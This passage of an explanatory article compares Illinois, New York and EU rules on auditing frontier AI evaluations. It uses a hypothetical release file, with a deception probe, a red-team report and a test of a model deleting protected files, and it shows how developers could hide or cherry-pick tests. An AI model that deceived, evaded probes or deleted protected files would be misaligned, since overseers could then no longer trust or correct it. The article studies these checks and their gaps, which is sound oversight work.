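The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to rerun any test. But the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have good reason to ask where an important figure came from. The developer pays the auditor, though the fee can't depend on the findings. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort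 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

New York came closer to requiring replay. As first signed, its RAISE Act required developers to record their tests in enough detail for "third-party replication", as the National Law Review puts it. A detailed description of the procedure would probably have satisfied that wording, even without seeds or batch sizes. The original law also required annual audits, but according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version dropped them and added public reports modelled on California's.

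So neither these laws nor the EU code nor STREAM asks for results that match bit for bit.

### One release file under both kinds of rule

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and assembles seven pieces of evidence. It keeps the weights secret but lets one auditor, who has complete records, rerun any computation in its offices. The LLM judge in the third item belongs to another company, which doesn't let outsiders replay it. All the figures are invented.

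| Evidence | Strict rule | What a weaker rule would require instead | Claim it could then support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match benchmark: 61% correct on 1,000 chemistry questions with an answer key | Counts | The model version, sample questions and a margin of error | The model would answer about 58–64% of similar questions correctly |
| Seeded sampled test: 300 runs of one simulated office task, with no protected file deleted | Counts | Seeds that the developer couldn't choose, or fresh runs by the auditor | On this task, the model deletes protected files at most about 1% of the time |
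| Judge-scored test: 94% of 400 harmful requests refused | Doesn't count | Human labels for a sample, and both of the judge's error rates | A corrected refusal rate, such as 93%, with a margin of several points |
| Probe reading: a deception probe flagged 1 reply in 400 | Counts | The probe's error rates on unfamiliar kinds of deception and on harmless fiction | A probe with known weaknesses found few warning signs |
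| Human trial: 150 beginners did no better in a laboratory with the model than without it | Doesn't count | A plan registered in advance, the analysis code, a confidence interval and an outside review | For similar beginners using this model, any benefit was probably below the top of the interval |
| Red-team report: two flaws found in three weeks, both patched | The saved attacks count, but the search doesn't | The attacks and patches, plus the share of planted flaws that the team found | The two attacks no longer work, and the team would probably have found a certain share of other flaws |
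| Incident log: 12 incidents during a limited release | Doesn't count, apart from model outputs that the auditor can replay | Inputs, outputs, causes, and how the developer looks for incidents | At least 12 failures happened, and an unknown number went unnoticed |

Under the strict rule, the developer could base its case on a chemistry quiz, one office task, a probe and two old attacks. It would have to leave out the only evidence about what beginners can do in a laboratory. If warnings count as safety claims too, critics couldn't cite most of the incident log either.

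The verdicts also depend on the auditor's access. If the developer let nobody run the model, all seven items would fail the strict rule, including the chemistry quiz. Vishwarupe and colleagues would still let the developer mention the items as context, but not use them to justify the release. Under their scheme, some evidence could move up a tier later, for instance if the developer agreed to a confidential review of the human trial.

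The weaker rules can reject evidence that exact replay would accept. If the seeds in the office test were hand-picked, fresh runs by the auditor could reveal it. A rule based on error rates would reject a probe that did no better than chance on new kinds of deception.

### What a developer could still hide

The strict rule doesn't reveal tests that a developer leaves out, and it gives the developer an excuse to omit some. If the human trial went badly, the developer could withhold the result and correctly say that the trial wouldn't have counted anyway. To warn about selective evidence, McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

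The tiers give developers a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their test material is, because a confidential review exposes a weak test to a few people instead of everyone. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let the panel reject an unjustified request for secrecy, and the conference could reject a paper if its authors made such a request in bad faith. But the panel would see only the claims in the inventory and the material that authors sent, so it couldn't tell if they had run six tests and mentioned only five in the paper.

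A developer could also make its judge's error rate look misleadingly low by measuring it on obvious cases, where any judge does well, and then using the judge on subtle ones. Readers need to know how the developer chose the labelled sample, but a dishonest developer could misdescribe that too.

Auditors can look for missing tests, but how much they find depends on the assurance level. At AAL-1 they largely take the company's word. At AAL-2 they can catch a company that reports only its best results, if they look in the right place. If a company misreported three of its 50 internal tests, an auditor who reproduces ten of the 50 at random has only about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three.

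At AAL-3, auditors compare the company's total computing use with what it has declared. This should expose a large secret training run but is unlikely to expose a secret refusal test, which needs very little computing time. Brundage and colleagues also suggest registering test plans in advance and paying rewards to whistleblowers, which seem more likely to help expose small tests.

The legal requirements also leave gaps. Under the EU code, the public gets at most a summary of the results, so a company could hide a weak test from everyone but the AI Office. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer follows a framework that the developer wrote itself. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but doesn't set the danger thresholds, so a developer could choose a very high threshold, follow its own rules and pass the audit every year.
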